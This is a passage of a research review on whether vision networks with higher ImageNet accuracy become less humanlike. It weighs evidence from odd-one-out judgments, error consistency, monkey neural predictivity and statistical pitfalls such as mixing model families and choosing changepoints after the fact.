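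If humanlikeness fell as ImageNet accuracy rose but not as other abilities improved, ImageNet would be the likely cause. A decline that also appeared with most of the other abilities would be much stronger evidence that more capable vision models are less humanlike in general.

Researchers could begin without training new networks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths have few-shot scores for 491 TIMM networks, and Linsley and colleagues have neural predictivity scores for about 350 networks from the same library. Many networks are probably in both sets, and comparing their scores would show whether the networks that learn best from a few examples are also worse models of monkey neurons.

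## Does the decline depend on how humanlikeness is measured?

The decline does depend on the measure. As ImageNet accuracy rises, humanlikeness falls on some tests, rises on others and hardly changes on several more. It falls on judgments of distorted patches, maps of important picture regions and some monkey recordings. It has almost no overall trend on odd-one-out choices. In Gokce and Schrimpf's study of 600 networks, agreement with primates' confusions kept rising while the match to neurons levelled off.

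The last result is especially useful because both trends come from the same networks. If ImageNet accuracy is a poor measure of capability, it ranks the networks wrongly, but it ranks them the same way for every test of humanlikeness, so this flaw can't explain why two tests show different trends. Training on ImageNet still could, because it might make networks less humanlike in some ways but not others.

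### Odd-one-out choices

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared ImageNet accuracy with choices that 5,301 people made about pictures from THINGS. The three pictures in each triplet always show different kinds of object, so there is no official right answer, only the one people tend to choose. To get a network's choice, the researchers took the lists of numbers *x*<sub>*i*</sub> and *x*<sub>*j*</sub> that represent two pictures near the end of the network and calculated

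*S*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> · *x*<sub>*j*</sub> / (‖*x*<sub>*i*</sub>‖ ‖*x*<sub>*j*</sub>‖).

The picture outside the most similar pair is the network's choice, and the noise ceiling is 67.22%.

The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was 0.099, so ImageNet accuracy explained about 1% of the variation in odd-one-out accuracy between models. The number of connections in a network made no difference either. Among models that learned from pictures paired with text, such as CLIP, the correlation was negative.

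The training objective mattered much more. A ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing matched 45.8% of the human choices, and one trained with cosine softmax, another variant of the usual objective, matched 52.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost identical (77.6% and 77.9%). Among networks trained without labels, SimCLR's match with the human choices was five percentage points higher than SwAV's, although SwAV was five points more accurate on ImageNet.

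The weak correlation could mean that triplets are a bad way to test networks. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues made 50,000 triplets from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. Each triplet had two pictures from one group and one from another, so category determined the odd one out, not human opinion. ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly (0.70) with success on these triplets.

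The control rules out the possibility that accurate networks can't do triplet tasks, or that *S* is a useless summary of their features. It also shows that networks get better at grouping pictures by category as their ImageNet accuracy rises. When a triplet contains three unrelated objects, people have to use other criteria, and higher accuracy does not seem to help with those.

Noise in the human choices is not a good explanation for the weak correlation. Networks trained on ImageNet made many errors even on triplets where people should agree strongly, while the image-text models made almost none.

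The size of the gap also depends on the kind of object. When the deciding feature was that two objects were vehicles, image-text models were among the worst and some ResNets were the best. For one animal-related feature, networks trained on ImageNet did worst.

### The same choices after fitting

Muttenthaler and colleagues also applied a linear transformation to each model's features, stretching and mixing them to better match human choices. They fitted it on some of the objects and tested it on others. The transformation raised every model's score and changed the direction of one of the trends.

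| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Odd-one-out accuracy (%) | After fitting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| SimCLR, a ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| SwAV, a ResNet-50 | ImageNet without labels | 74.9 | 42.3 | 51.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.7 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
| ResNet-50 with cosine softmax | ImageNet | 77.9 | 52.8 | 56.7 |
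| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Pictures with text | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion labelled pictures | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |

Across all models, the correlation with ImageNet accuracy was still weak after fitting, at about 0.2. But among the ten image-text models it went from negative to positive, reaching 0.90 based on the published scores, although those scores span only 1.3 points. The more accurate image-text models therefore contain at least as much of the information behind human choices as the less accurate ones. They look less humanlike without fitting because of how much weight their features give that information.

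Some signs of a decline remain after fitting. The nine convolutional networks that trained only on ImageNet and exceeded 81% accuracy scored 50–53% after fitting. The 16 networks from the transfer study by Kornblith and colleagues, with accuracies of 72–81%, all scored 55–56%.

This gap seems to come mainly from the training recipe. Of the collection's two versions of ResNet-152, the one with 79.3% accuracy scored 56.0% after fitting, and the one with 82.3% accuracy scored 50.7%. The score rose slightly with accuracy among the 16 networks, which share a recipe, and also rose slightly from the smallest EfficientNet to the largest. But among three ResNets with a newer recipe, the score fell as accuracy rose. The recipes that produce the highest ImageNet accuracy may therefore make features less humanlike on this test, even if accuracy itself does not.

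### Mistakes on distorted pictures

Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models and 90 people on the same distorted pictures, which people saw for a fifth of a second. The best models recognised most kinds of distorted picture at least as accurately as people did, but got different pictures wrong. In many cases, models trained on 10 to 1,000 times more data had higher error consistency, meaning that their mistakes were more like people's, though only with some kinds of distortion.

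Models trained on more data are usually more accurate on ImageNet too, so this is evidence against a general decline. The evidence is indirect because the main comparison was between training set sizes, not ImageNet accuracy.

The same study shows that two measures of humanlikeness can move in opposite directions. People who see a cat's outline filled with elephant skin usually say "cat", while most networks go by the texture. The more strongly the researchers' ResNet-50s were trained to resist misleading pictures, the more they went by shape, as people do. But the same training made them worse at recognizing randomly distorted pictures, and rotating pictures by 90 degrees halved their accuracy.

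In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these human data and found that which type of model is most humanlike depends on how hard the pictures are. They sorted the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy and discarded those that reduced people to guessing. They then combined error consistency with a stricter measure (how often a person and a model give the same wrong answer) and divided the result by the agreement between people.

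| Type of model | Mild distortion | Strong distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text models | More humanlike than transformers | More humanlike than convolutional networks |
| Convolutional networks | More humanlike than transformers | Least humanlike |
| Vision transformers | Least humanlike | About as humanlike as image-text models |

The transformers were usually more accurate than the convolutional networks on clear pictures. The more accurate type could therefore appear less humanlike in a study that used only mild distortions, and more humanlike in one that used only strong distortions. This is a comparison between types, not a trend across levels of accuracy. The types are also not strictly separated, because Xu and colleagues list EfficientNet, a convolutional design, among the transformers.

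The transformers' low scores on mild distortions may also partly reflect the limit on error consistency for models that outperform people. Dividing by human agreement does not remove this limit, because two people usually have similar accuracies. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) describes a proposal to rescale κ between the lowest and highest values that the two accuracies allow, but itself uses the standard measure.

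Small changes to the test can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before showing them to a large version of CLIP. Without changing the model, this raised its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.37, above the previous record of 0.31.

The previous record belonged to Imagen, a model that generates pictures. Other researchers had suggested that learning to generate pictures made it humanlike, but Imagen also shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank CLIP's input in the same way, its error consistency reached 0.35.

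Blurring probably works because people see little fine detail in a picture shown for a fifth of a second. It may also bring a model's accuracy closer to people's, which alone allows a higher κ. In either case, some of the apparent difference between models and people comes from giving models detail that people barely had time to see. If the most accurate models use that detail best, they will look especially unlike people on this test.

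### Pictures that divide classifiers

The newest direct test found no clear relationship between ImageNet accuracy and humanlikeness. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied classifiers trained to resist small image changes designed to fool them. To create pictures on which these classifiers strongly disagree, they took two at a time and gave each a different target, such as "lion" and "race car". A search program then adjusted the input to a picture generator until each classifier confidently labeled the picture as its own target.

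The researchers made 1,008 such pictures from four classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two targets, with ten people judging each picture. People largely agreed with one another, and a person's choice matched the majority of the others about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices only 49–51% of the time on the pictures designed to make the classifiers disagree, which is no better than guessing.

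That result comes from a deliberately harsh test, since the search looked for each classifier's weak points. The researchers therefore also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average (range 60.7% to 73.2%), while two people matched each other 81.3% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues then tested whether two measures of agreement were correlated with three properties of the 17 classifiers, namely size, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures and accuracy on pictures altered to fool them. The six rank correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was statistically significant, so more accurate classifiers were not clearly more or less humanlike.

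A moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed. With 17 classifiers, a rank correlation has to be below about −0.49 to be significant, even before correcting for testing six correlations. The classifiers' accuracies also ranged only from 69.6% to 79.6%, which leaves out most of the range where Linsley and colleagues report that neural predictivity declines.

Design may matter more than accuracy here too. On pictures created to make the other classifiers disagree, a ResNet-101 with 71.0% accuracy matched people better than a Swin transformer with 79.7%. A ConvNeXt with 78.8% accuracy also matched people better than the Swin once the researchers took confidence into account.

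### Patches and whole pictures

Low-level tests of fine visual detail, such as the Perceptual Score, show the clearest decline. Kumar and colleagues got higher scores by comparing the overall statistics of image patches instead of comparing the patches position by position, but the inverted U remained.

Measuring humanlikeness with judgments about whole pictures might give a different result. The main dataset of such judgments is NIGHTS (Fu et al., 2023). According to *DiffSim* (2024), a paper on another similarity measure, NIGHTS has 20,019 triplets, each with a reference picture and two altered versions, plus human judgments of which version is more similar to the reference. The pictures in a triplet are variations on one another, unlike those in THINGS, so the task falls between judging distortions and judging meaning.

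No published study appears to have plotted NIGHTS scores against ImageNet accuracy, so it is unknown whether the inverted U holds on NIGHTS. The available comparisons show only that success on patches does not guarantee success on whole pictures. In *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026), a new model of human judgments outperformed all the compared measures on the patches used for the Perceptual Score, but did worse on NIGHTS than DreamSim, a measure built from large modern networks.

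DreamSim's lead on NIGHTS is unsurprising because its developers used NIGHTS to build it, as *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) points out. On another set of similarity judgments, its results were mixed. These results therefore don't establish that modern networks are worse than old ones on patches but better on whole pictures. A fair test would be to score the 722 networks that Kumar and colleagues trained, or a similar set, on NIGHTS without further training.

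Other evidence suggests that low-level and high-level humanlikeness are largely separate. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* describes models trained further to match people's judgments of meaning. Their scores on the distorted patches hardly changed, though most rose slightly.

Two measures of humanlikeness can move in opposite directions within one model. In *Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) tracked CLIP during training. Its agreement with people's ratings of picture quality peaked early and then gradually fell. Over the same period, it came to rely more on shape and less on texture, as people do, and became less sensitive to noise. The researchers suggest that the model first learns fine visual detail and later replaces it with more abstract features.

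This pattern resembles the early peak that Kumar and colleagues found in ResNets. CLIP learns from captions instead of ImageNet's labels, so ImageNet's dog-breed categories and labelling errors probably didn't cause its decline. The decline in humanlikeness on low-level judgments may therefore be real and fairly general, but it doesn't show that more capable models are less humanlike overall.

How well networks capture similarity in meaning seems to level off during training instead of falling. *Inspecting Training Dynamics of Similarity Development in Supervised Vision Networks* (2025) tracked how well the similarity between classes in a network matched their similarity in meaning. Most of the improvement in this match came in the first 25 passes through the training data, while accuracy kept improving substantially for 50 to 100 passes. The study did not use human judgments, so it is only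 indirect evidence about humanlikeness.

### Tests that use ImageNet pictures

If odd pictures in ImageNet caused the decline, tests that use those pictures should show it more than others do. They don't.

| Test | Pictures | Change as ImageNet accuracy rises |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-importance alignment | ImageNet | Falls among the more accurate networks |
| Arranging pictures by similarity (Muttenthaler and colleagues) | 118 from ImageNet | No trend among ImageNet models; falls among image-text models |
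| Similarity judgments (Roads and Love) | ImageNet | No improvement |
| Pictures that divide classifiers (Reznik and colleagues) | From a generator trained on ImageNet | No significant trend |
| Odd-one-out accuracy | THINGS | Almost no trend; falls among image-text models |
| Perceptual Score | Patches from other photo collections | Rises, then falls |
| Neural predictivity, Brain-Score recordings | Objects pasted onto backgrounds | Rises, then falls or levels off, depending on the study |
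| Neural predictivity, Harvard recordings | Photographs that resemble ImageNet | Falls among the more accurate networks |

The third row comes from *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings* (Roads and Love, 2020). They collected human similarity judgments for ImageNet's validation pictures and found that more complex models with better benchmark scores did not match the judgments any better.

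The second row is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their models on two smaller sets of judgments, in which 20 people arranged pictures on a screen so that similar ones were close together. The results for both sets resembled those for THINGS, even though one set used ImageNet pictures. Among ImageNet models, ImageNet accuracy did not predict how well a model matched human judgments. Among image-text models, more accurate models tended to match them less well.

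Familiar pictures can still bias a test in other ways. Wolff and colleagues note that the standard test of error consistency uses distorted pictures from ImageNet's training set. Many of the networks therefore trained on the undistorted originals, which the people in the experiment had probably never seen. This may raise the networks' accuracy above people's on some distortions and so lower their error consistency with people.

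Feature-importance alignment also depends on ImageNet because the usual maps require a network with outputs for ImageNet's classes. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* reports this measure only for classifiers with those outputs. Models such as CLIP lack them unless researchers add them, yet these models match odd-one-out choices best after fitting. The measure most closely tied to ImageNet therefore tends to leave out models that might weaken the decline.

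### Can importance maps be trusted?

Feature-importance alignment also relies on maps accurately showing what a network uses. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) cites a well-known result from 2018 that convincing maps can fail to reflect what a network has learned. According to *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026), one reason is that most maps rely on gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change in the input and can be erratic in deep networks. Covering parts of the picture and seeing how the output changes avoids this problem, but requires running the network many times for each map.

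Unreliable maps could contribute to the decline only if they get worse as networks become more accurate. There is some reason to suspect that they do. *LeGrad* (2024), which introduces a mapping method for transformers, shows examples in which the useful information comes mostly from the last layers in small models but also from earlier layers in large ones. A method that uses only the last layers would therefore miss more in a large model.

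That problem should not affect the maps that Fel and colleagues used, because their gradients pass through every layer on the way back to the pixels. Erratic gradients could still affect them. Evidence from other studies of transformers is also hard to apply here, because the same method name can refer to different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that papers using one popular method often did not specify which layer they used or how they combined the parts of the network's attention.

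No study seems to have tested directly whether maps become less accurate as networks grow. Researchers could test this by covering the regions each map marks as important and measuring how much the network's confidence falls. If it falls as much in large networks as in small ones, poor maps can't explain the decline in humanlikeness.

### What fitted mappings hide

Neural predictivity and the fitted version of the odd-one-out test both adjust a model's features to the human or monkey data before scoring them, which may give quite different models similar scores.

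Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how serious this is for odd-one-out choices. They took 20 vision models and fitted each to about 4.5 million human choices. If *X* contains a model's features for every picture, fitting finds a matrix *W* and calculates the similarities

*S* = (*XW*)(*XW*)<sup>T</sup>.

The model then gives the probability that people will pick picture *a* as the odd one out from *a*, *b* and *c*:

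*P*(*a*) = exp(*S*<sub>*bc*</sub>/*T*) / [exp(*S*<sub>*ab*</sub>/*T*) + exp(*S*<sub>*ac*</sub>/*T*) + exp(*S*<sub>*bc*</sub>/*T*)].

Picture *a* is thus a likely choice when *b* and *c* are similar. The number *T* controls how random the choices are, and the researchers set it so that simulated people were as inconsistent as real ones. *W* gives the model a great deal of freedom because it contains about 4.2 million adjustable numbers for a ResNet-50, whose last layer has 2,048 features.

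Next, they used each fitted model in turn to generate simulated human choices. They fitted all 20 models to these choices from scratch and checked which best predicted new ones. The model that generated the choices should predict best, since it is the correct answer by construction.

The correct model got the top score less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets to learn from, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time even with 4.2 million. Picking at random would be right 5% of the time, so the test is informative, but a researcher who trusted the top score would often choose the wrong model. Giving every model the same number of features did not help.

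The mistakes were also systematic. A version of CLIP often scored highest on choices that another model had generated. The models that were often outscored on their own data included EfficientNet-B7, NASNet Large and Inception-ResNet-V2, all classifiers with ImageNet accuracies above 80%. Fitting had to change these models' similarities a lot to match people, and Avitan and Golan found that such models were harder to identify. If human vision worked like one of these accurate classifiers, the fitted test might well give a different model a higher score.

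Less fitting, or none, made the correct model easier to identify but made the models worse at predicting real human choices. There is no obviously right amount of fitting, since a model without any may score badly only because it gives useful features the wrong weight, while too much makes the model's original similarities hardly matter.

Some trends based on fitted scores may still be reliable despite these results. Detecting a trend across hundreds of models is easier than identifying one model out of 20, because errors in individual scores can average out. But they won't average out if they favour certain types of model and those types also differ in accuracy, as they did here. Avitan and Golan simulated only behaviour, and caution that the 80% figure doesn't apply to neural recordings, which are too different. Researchers could run the same check on neural predictivity by generating artificial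 recordings from an accurate network and testing whether less accurate networks score higher at predicting them.

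## Could the choice of models and accuracy range produce the decline?

The choice of models could account for much of the reported decline in neural predictivity, but not for the decline in the Perceptual Score. Most of the studies pool existing networks that differ in design, training data and training recipe. In such a pool, humanlikeness can fall as accuracy rises even if the two rise together within every family of networks. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one setting of one network at a time, and the Perceptual Score still declined. No study appears to have done the same for monkey neurons at high accuracy, and the two groups with the most data on those neurons disagree.

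### Brown University and EPFL

Linsley and colleagues at Brown report that neural predictivity falls among accurate networks. Gokce and Schrimpf, at the Swiss university EPFL, report that it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Both groups measured accuracy on ImageNet and used the Brain-Score recordings from inferotemporal cortex, so neither the accuracy benchmark nor the recordings can explain the disagreement. Their networks and methods differ much more.

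| | Brown University (2023 and 2025) | EPFL (2025 and 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 104 from Brain-Score; 135 and later several hundred from TIMM | More than 600 trained by the researchers |
| Training | Many recipes and datasets | ImageNet or Ecoset, in whole or in part, with few recipes |
| Highest accuracy | About 90% | 78.3% is the highest figure given |
| Recordings from inferotemporal cortex | Brain-Score and Harvard | Brain-Score, and in 2026 also THINGS pictures |
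| Layer compared with the neurons | The best-fitting layer of each network | One layer per design and brain area, fixed beforehand |
| Trend | Lines through the best networks | Curves that can only level off, and correlations across all networks |

The accuracy ranges explain part of the disagreement. A decline that began at 80% or 85% would fit both sets of results, because the EPFL networks barely reach those accuracies. But the Brown group puts the start of the decline at about 70% on the Brain-Score recordings. Between 70% and 78%, both groups tested models against the same neurons, and their results conflict.

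The fitting method is unlikely to have caused the decline. Picking the best layer gives deep networks more chances to get a high score by luck, and accurate networks tend to be deep, so any effect of the Brown method should be to hide a decline. Gokce and Schrimpf chose layers and scored networks on the same recordings, which could also inflate scores, but they got almost identical results on a private part of the Brain-Score data.

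Training recipes are a better candidate. Gokce and Schrimpf trained most of their designs for 100 passes with the same settings, and altered the pictures only by random cropping and flipping. The TIMM library contains many networks trained with newer recipes that produce higher accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one such recipe made a ResNet-152 three points more accurate but a worse match to people's odd-one-out choices. If newer recipes also make networks worse at predicting neurons, the decline would show up in the Brown pool and not among the EPFL ResNets. But recipes can't be the whole explanation, because the EPFL group trained its ConvNeXts and vision transformers with the recipes of their original designers, and these networks levelled off at about the same level as the rest.

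The groups also summarise their plots differently. Suppose networks at 70% accuracy have neural predictivity scores between 0.38 and 0.50, averaging 0.44, and networks at 85% have scores between 0.44 and 0.48, averaging 0.46. A line through the best networks would fall by 0.02, but the correlation across all the networks would be positive because the average rises by 0.02.

Gokce and Schrimpf describe their plateau as consistent with the 2023 Brown results. That overstates the agreement, because a plateau implies that more accurate networks will predict neurons about as well as today's do, while a decline implies that they will do worse. Between 70% and 78% accuracy, the EPFL results deserve more weight because the researchers controlled how the models were trained. Above that range, almost all the evidence comes from the Brown models, so it matters a great deal whether the choice of those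 models could have produced the trend.

### How mixing families can reverse a trend

Take two imaginary families of three networks each.

| Family | Accuracy (%) | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70, 75, 80 | 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 |
| B | 80, 85, 90 | 0.36, 0.38, 0.40 |

Within each family, humanlikeness is 0.04 higher for every ten additional points of accuracy. Across all six networks, however, the correlation between accuracy and humanlikeness is about −0.48, and a straight line through the data falls by 0.032 for every ten points. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

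The decline in the pool happens because family B is more accurate and, for some reason unrelated to accuracy, less humanlike. At 80% accuracy, where the families overlap, B scores 0.12 lower than A on humanlikeness. The cause might be B's training data, recipe or design. The decline is real among these six networks, but it doesn't show that making a network more accurate makes it less humanlike.

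The usual remedy is to give each family its own starting level and estimate one shared slope:

humanlikeness = *a*<sub>family</sub> + *b* × accuracy + error.

In the example *b* is +0.004 per point, whereas the pooled slope is −0.0032.

The Brown studies report trends pooled across different kinds of models. Fel and colleagues plotted together convolutional networks, vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained for robustness, and did not take one design and vary it. In the 2023 monkey study, Linsley and colleagues illustrated the decline by comparing a ConvNeXt with a ResNet, which belong to different families.

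A 2025 result counts somewhat against the mixing explanation. Linsley and colleagues found that, among the more accurate networks, neither the type of network nor the kind of training data explained neural predictivity. If transformers as a group, for example, had caused the decline, network type should have mattered. But the categories were broad. The researchers recorded whether a network had trained only on ImageNet or also on larger collections. They did not record details such as label smoothing, which can change a network's features a lot while barely changing its accuracy.

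### Changing one network at a time

For the Perceptual Score, mixing model families isn't a serious objection, because Kumar and colleagues varied one setting at a time in each of five networks. The table shows each network's usual score and how much the best value of each setting changed it. A central crop means training on the middle of each picture instead of on random parts.

| Network | Usual score | Length of training | Weight decay | Width | Depth | Central crop |
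|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-6 | 69.1 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.4 | – | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | +1.5 | +0.7 | +0.4 | – | +0.7 |
| ResNet-200 | 67.6 | +1.9 | +1.3 | +0.2 | – | +1.2 |
| ViT-B/8 | 67.6 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| ViT-L/4 | 67.9 | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Most of these gains came with a loss of accuracy. Each is the best result from a series of settings, so luck could explain a gain of 0.2, but it is much less likely to explain one of 1.9.

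The exceptions mostly fit the inverted U. Central crops lowered ViT-L/4's accuracy below the level where its score peaks, and in that range the score falls as accuracy falls. ResNet-200 is harder to explain, because its score peaked slightly at its normal width, while ResNet-6 and ResNet-50 scored highest at a quarter of theirs.

So for judgments of distorted patches, the decline appears even among models of the same design. This doesn't carry over to predicting monkey neurons. Among the vision transformers that Gokce and colleagues trained, the large version predicted brain responses slightly better than the small one.

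### Trends drawn through the best networks

Linsley and colleagues drew their lines through the Pareto frontier, the networks that no other network beats on both scores. Under that definition, the frontier can only slope downwards, even for random data, because any network that is both less accurate and less humanlike than another is excluded. The 2025 plots also contain rising lines, so the researchers must have used a looser definition for those, presumably the most humanlike networks at each level of accuracy.

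The looser definition has its own problem. The best of many scores tends to be higher than the best of a few, even when all the networks are equally good. Suppose neural predictivity has really levelled off at 0.45, and individual networks vary around that value with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of *n* independent networks will on average score

0.45 + 0.02 × *m*<sub>*n*</sub>,

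where *m*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 2.54 for 111 draws and 1.03 for four.

The 2025 comparison had 111 networks within the human range of accuracy and four above it. Even without any decline, the best of the 111 should score about 0.50 and the best of the four about 0.47, so the line would fall by 0.03. The four all come from one family, EVA, so they are even less likely to include an unusually high score.

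A falling line through the best networks is therefore weak evidence of a decline unless the average falls too or the researchers compare equal numbers of networks at each accuracy. The decline may still be more than noise, because the real scatter might be smaller than 0.02 or the fall larger than 0.03.

The frontier is a reasonable thing to examine for someone who wants the best available model of inferotemporal cortex, because that person cares about the best networks, not the average ones. It shows that choosing the most accurate network is a bad way to find that model, whatever the reason.

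### Changepoints chosen after the fact

Linsley and colleagues name a different network as the changepoint in each of the three 2025 plots (VOneGRCNN-52e-full, TResNet and a robust Wide ResNet-50) and give no rule for choosing these networks.

If someone picks the network with the highest humanlikeness score as the changepoint, every more accurate network will have a lower score by definition. If humanlikeness has levelled off and the scores are noisy, the highest score will usually be inflated by chance, and the plot will appear to rise to that network and then fall.

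Searching for the best place to split the data also makes ordinary significance tests too lenient. If ten independent splits were tested, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 40%. Real candidate splits share most of their data, so the chance would be lower, but still above 5%.

Researchers could avoid this by choosing the changepoint with half of the networks and testing for a decline in the other half. They should keep each family of networks in the same half, because near-copies in both halves would make the test too easy.

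### Networks that are not independent

Those near-copies are common. The list of TIMM networks in the 2023 study covers 23 families, and about a third of the entries are ResNets or plain vision transformers. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* found that networks are much more similar within families than between them, so a hundred related networks provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones.

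A standard formula gives a rough idea of the loss. If there are *m* networks per family, and members of a family resemble one another in accuracy and humanlikeness with correlations of *r*<sub>*x*</sub> and *r*<sub>*y*</sub>, the uncertainty of a pooled slope, expressed as a variance, grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*<sub>*x*</sub>*r*<sub>*y*</sub>.

With 135 networks in 23 families, *m* is about 5.9. If both correlations were 0.7, which is only a guess, the factor would be 3.4 and the 135 networks would be equivalent to about 40 independent ones. A correlation between accuracy and humanlikeness would then have to be stronger than about 0.31 to be statistically significant, instead of 0.17.

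The EPFL results have the same weakness. The roughly 620 networks include only 335 different set-ups, which use 60 designs. The other networks repeat one of these set-ups from a different random starting point. The correlations are large enough to survive a correction for this, but the p-values that Gokce and colleagues report are too small.

### Crowding at the top of the accuracy scale

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and wrong labels lower the practical limit further, so the best networks crowd together. This can make a steady decline in humanlikeness look steeper near the top. For example, if humanlikeness dropped by 0.02 each time a network halved its error rate, it would fall by 0.001 per percentage point between 60% and 80% accuracy, and by 0.002 per point between 80% and 90%. But crowding changes only the spacing of the networks, so it can't turn a rise into a fall.

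It also matters which pictures separate the crowded networks. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 11 very different models on the ImageNet validation set, including a tiny convolutional network, a vision transformer, BagNet33 and CLIP. It classed 46.0% of the pictures as "trivial", because all the models or all but one got them right, and 11.5% as "impossible", because all or all but one got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could distinguish the models to any great extent.

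Meding and colleagues trained 13 variants of ResNet-18 with different settings, including different designs, and the variants made similar errors. All 13 were right on the same 48.2% of the pictures and wrong on the same 14.3%. Error consistency between the variants was about 0.7, whether the researchers changed the whole design or only allowed some randomness in the hardware. This is another reason to doubt that networks from different families count as independent.

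Label errors explain only a small part of the impossible pictures, and CIFAR-100 shows the same split, so the pattern isn't unique to ImageNet. People who were shown one trivial and one impossible picture could also tell which was easier for networks 81% of the time.

When Meding and colleagues kept only the pictures in between, error consistency dropped sharply, in many cases almost to zero. Some of that drop was inevitable because they had removed the pictures on which the models agreed. But the result still suggests that models that look almost identical on the full test can differ a lot on the pictures that determine their ranking.

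The ranking itself is still reliable. If two networks disagree on a tenth of the 50,000 validation pictures, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is only 0.14 points, so a one-point lead is almost certainly real. It is less certain that the lead reflects better vision in general. A one-point lead amounts to 500 pictures, all from the minority that some networks get right and others get wrong. If many of those pictures are odd in some way, the most accurate networks are the ones that handle odd pictures best, and there is no obvious reason why they should also be the most humanlike.

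### Replies from those who report the decline

Linsley and colleagues can point out that the decline appears in several datasets. They found it in three sets of Brain-Score recordings and in recordings from two monkeys at the Harvard laboratory. They also divided the Harvard monkeys' neural responses into 40-millisecond windows and found a similar trade-off in the windows they had not used for their main results. Fel and colleagues found the decline in three sets of human data.

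This makes it unlikely that a quirk of one experiment is responsible. It doesn't address the objection about the choice of models, because the researchers drew on similar collections of public networks each time. If family B is less humanlike than family A, it will score lower and the pooled trend will fall on every dataset. To rule that out, researchers have to change the networks as well as the recordings.

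The decision variable correlation study, done outside Brown, is a better reply. It measures, image by image, how similar the decisions read out from a network's activity are to those read out from monkey neurons. It reports a strong negative correlation between this similarity and ImageNet accuracy. The correlation covers all the networks in the plot, so neither the frontier nor a convenient changepoint can have produced it. But the networks come from several families, and mixing families could have produced the correlation.

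The harmonized networks predicted the monkey neurons better than any ordinary network, which shows that the ordinary ones had not reached the highest score the recordings allow. But the six harmonized networks have accuracies between 69.3% and 78.6%, so they don't show what is possible near 90% accuracy.

The most useful next step would be to estimate the slope within families from existing scores. TIMM contains many networks in several sizes with nearly the same recipe, including ConvNeXts and the EVA family. If the larger, more accurate members of these families predict neurons worse than the smaller ones, mixing families does not explain the decline. If they predict neurons equally well or better, the decline comes from differences between families, and the next question is what the newer families have in common.
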